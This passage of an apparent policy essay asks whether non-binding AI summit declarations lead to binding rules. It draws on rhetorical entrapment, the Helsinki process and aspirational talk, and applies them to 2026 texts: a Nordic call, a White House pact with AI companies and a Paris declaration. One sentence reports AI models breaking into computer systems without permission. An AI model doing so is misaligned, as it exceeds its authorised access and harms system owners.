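The indicators need testing against cases whose outcome we know. The 1975 declaration on torture would have scored poorly, because it contained no timetable for a treaty and created no body to check on governments. The treaty came anyway, after pressure from Amnesty International and a draft from Sweden. What campaigners and friendly governments do after the signing may matter more than what the text contains. Floridi says that the argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. One treaty doesn't meet that test, but it should make us cautious about using a declaration's text to predict whether a binding agreement will follow.

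### When others quote the words back

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig developed the theory of rhetorical entrapment in a 2001 article on the EU's eastern enlargement. In the early 1990s several members, including France, expected to lose money or influence if poorer countries joined, and preferred a looser association. But Western European governments had said for decades that their community was open to the continent's democracies. The applicants and their supporters inside the EU kept quoting these statements. Opponents couldn't reject the principle without damaging their standing as members of a liberal community, so they gave way even though their interests had not changed.

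Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that interests explain most of the decision to enlarge, because enlargement cost existing members little and offered them larger markets and more stable neighbours. If so, the quotations may have mattered less than Schimmelfennig thinks.

A non-binding text can start the process. In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included non-binding promises on human rights. Dissidents in Moscow founded a group the next year to document violations. Western diplomats used such evidence at follow-up conferences in Belgrade and Madrid. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that this contributed to the end of communist rule. The process was slow and dangerous, however, and the Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the people who had acted on the agreement's promises.

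Entrapment requires words definite enough to quote and a speaker who still wants the audience's respect. It fails if the speaker openly leaves the community, as the Trump administration did in Paris when it rejected the language of safety. It also fails if the speaker can answer with another norm that everyone accepts. Ministers who have signed a summit declaration can nearly always cite innovation, which the same texts endorse.

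At the Helsinki conferences, critics could regularly ask what governments had done. The AI summits also recur, but their hosts have not used them to ask the same question, even when the threshold deadline passed.

### Talk that runs ahead of practice

Entrapment works on governments that would rather not act, but words might also change a government that is at least half willing. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, study "aspirational talk", in which an organization describes itself in a way its practice cannot yet match. Their examples come from corporate social responsibility and include a company that announces it will be carbon-neutral before it knows how.

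Speakers control what they do by speaking, such as making a promise, but not what their words go on to cause. Employees, customers and critics interpret the words, argue about them and make demands. Even a vague statement can become a promise if enough people treat it as one, and an organization that foresees this may feel committed to what it has said.

Christensen and colleagues describe four settings for such talk: exploring ideas, formulating an aim, implementing it and evaluating the result. People exploring ideas need some protection from demands for immediate action, or they will suggest only what they already know how to do. When managers formulate an aim, they often keep it vague so that people who disagree can all support it. On this account, the vagueness of the Bletchley Declaration may have been useful, since it let the United States and China sign the same text.

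The settings overlap and can come in any order, but the sequence of summits is still odd. Governments explored at Bletchley and began to formulate at Seoul. Paris was the natural place to start implementing, but they moved to other subjects instead.

Aspirational talk can fail if an organization keeps its words separate from its actions for too long, because the people inside it become disillusioned. Deliberate vagueness can also make outsiders cynical. For example, the oil company BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" attracted parodies and, presumably unintentionally, increased the pressure on the company to give up fossil fuels.

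The theory is hard to refute because a government can describe almost any gap between words and deeds as unfinished work. The most useful evidence would be cases where people later built something on those words.

### Two responses to the same alarm

In September 2026, governments produced two texts on frontier AI within eight days. Both followed a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into computer systems without permission.

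On 21 September Norway and Finland led the release of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It launched with signatories from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing.

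The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This goes well beyond anything in the summit declarations, but it is still only a request. The leaders also left it unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since companies can hardly impose a mandate on themselves. For EU members, the AI Act already imposes some binding duties.

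The leaders did not name Bletchley, Seoul or any other AI summit, referring only to "existing international mechanisms". Their interest in thresholds recalls the Seoul plan, and ten of the twenty countries had signed at Bletchley. But Norway and Finland had signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts, and the leaders gave recent incidents as their reason for acting. The summits may have made such language familiar to diplomats, though the call contains no direct evidence of this.

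The call is some evidence against the crying wolf effect. If three years of declarations had exhausted governments' willingness to respond, these leaders would have had little reason to ask for more than before. Floridi could fairly answer that their response to a real danger was another declaration.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six AI companies agreed to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing" and a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". According to Duball, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the controls. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no means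 of enforcing it.

Neither Basu nor Duball connects the new pact with a summit, although all six companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those commitments include a promise to hold back a model that is too risky, and neither account of the pact describes a promise that strong.

This is a much better case for Floridi. Duball calls the pact a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Opinions of the pact differ, but both critics and supporters see it as a form of self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that companies remain free to define their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,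 welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation.

Even if the pact substituted for a law, it did not necessarily prevent one. Congress was already at an impasse and the president was already opposed, so there would probably have been no federal law that autumn even without the pact. Showing that it blocked legislation would require finding politicians who dropped their support for a law because the companies had signed. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, publicly called the pact a start, which counts against the idea that it blocked legislation. The administration had also shown that it would use legal powers when sufficiently alarmed, by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

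### A second declaration from Paris

The clearest link between the summits and later rules appeared on 9 November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), a separate text from the Paris Statement of 2025. The signatories named the September call and the companies' Seoul commitments among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for their cooperation, but did not name the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Seoul commitments they chose to build on came from companies rather than governments and were among the most definite promises made at any summit.

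| Text | Review | Link to binding rules | Who is to act | Monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | None | Mandatory testing and perhaps an international institution, with no date | Companies, governments and UN members, with separate tasks | Shared reports of serious incidents |
| White House commitment | Board committees review companies' controls | A vague mention of future laws | Six companies | Outside evaluators |
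| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize, with no date | Governments and developers, with some separate tasks | Published results of evaluations |

By Floridi's indicators, the November text is an advance on the earlier summit declarations. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, which would give outsiders something to check. Aspirational statements need this sort of later use to count as more than talk.

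The list of signatories is less encouraging. The UK, France and Japan, which were missing from the call in September, signed in November, but the United States and China did not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Mistral signed a new set of promises, although METR listed it as having no safety framework despite its promise at Seoul. There is still no deadline for any of this.

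Floridi's complaint about the number of such texts has also become harder to dismiss. Three days later, two of the same governments signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers subjects from computing and defence to AI security. They stated that it created no rights or obligations. It was the fourth non-binding text on AI in under eight weeks.

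The November declaration gives critics better material than the earlier ones. Its signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities. The British government signed it without passing the AI law that Labour promised. Members of Parliament who want that law can ask ministers which authority is meant to provide the oversight.
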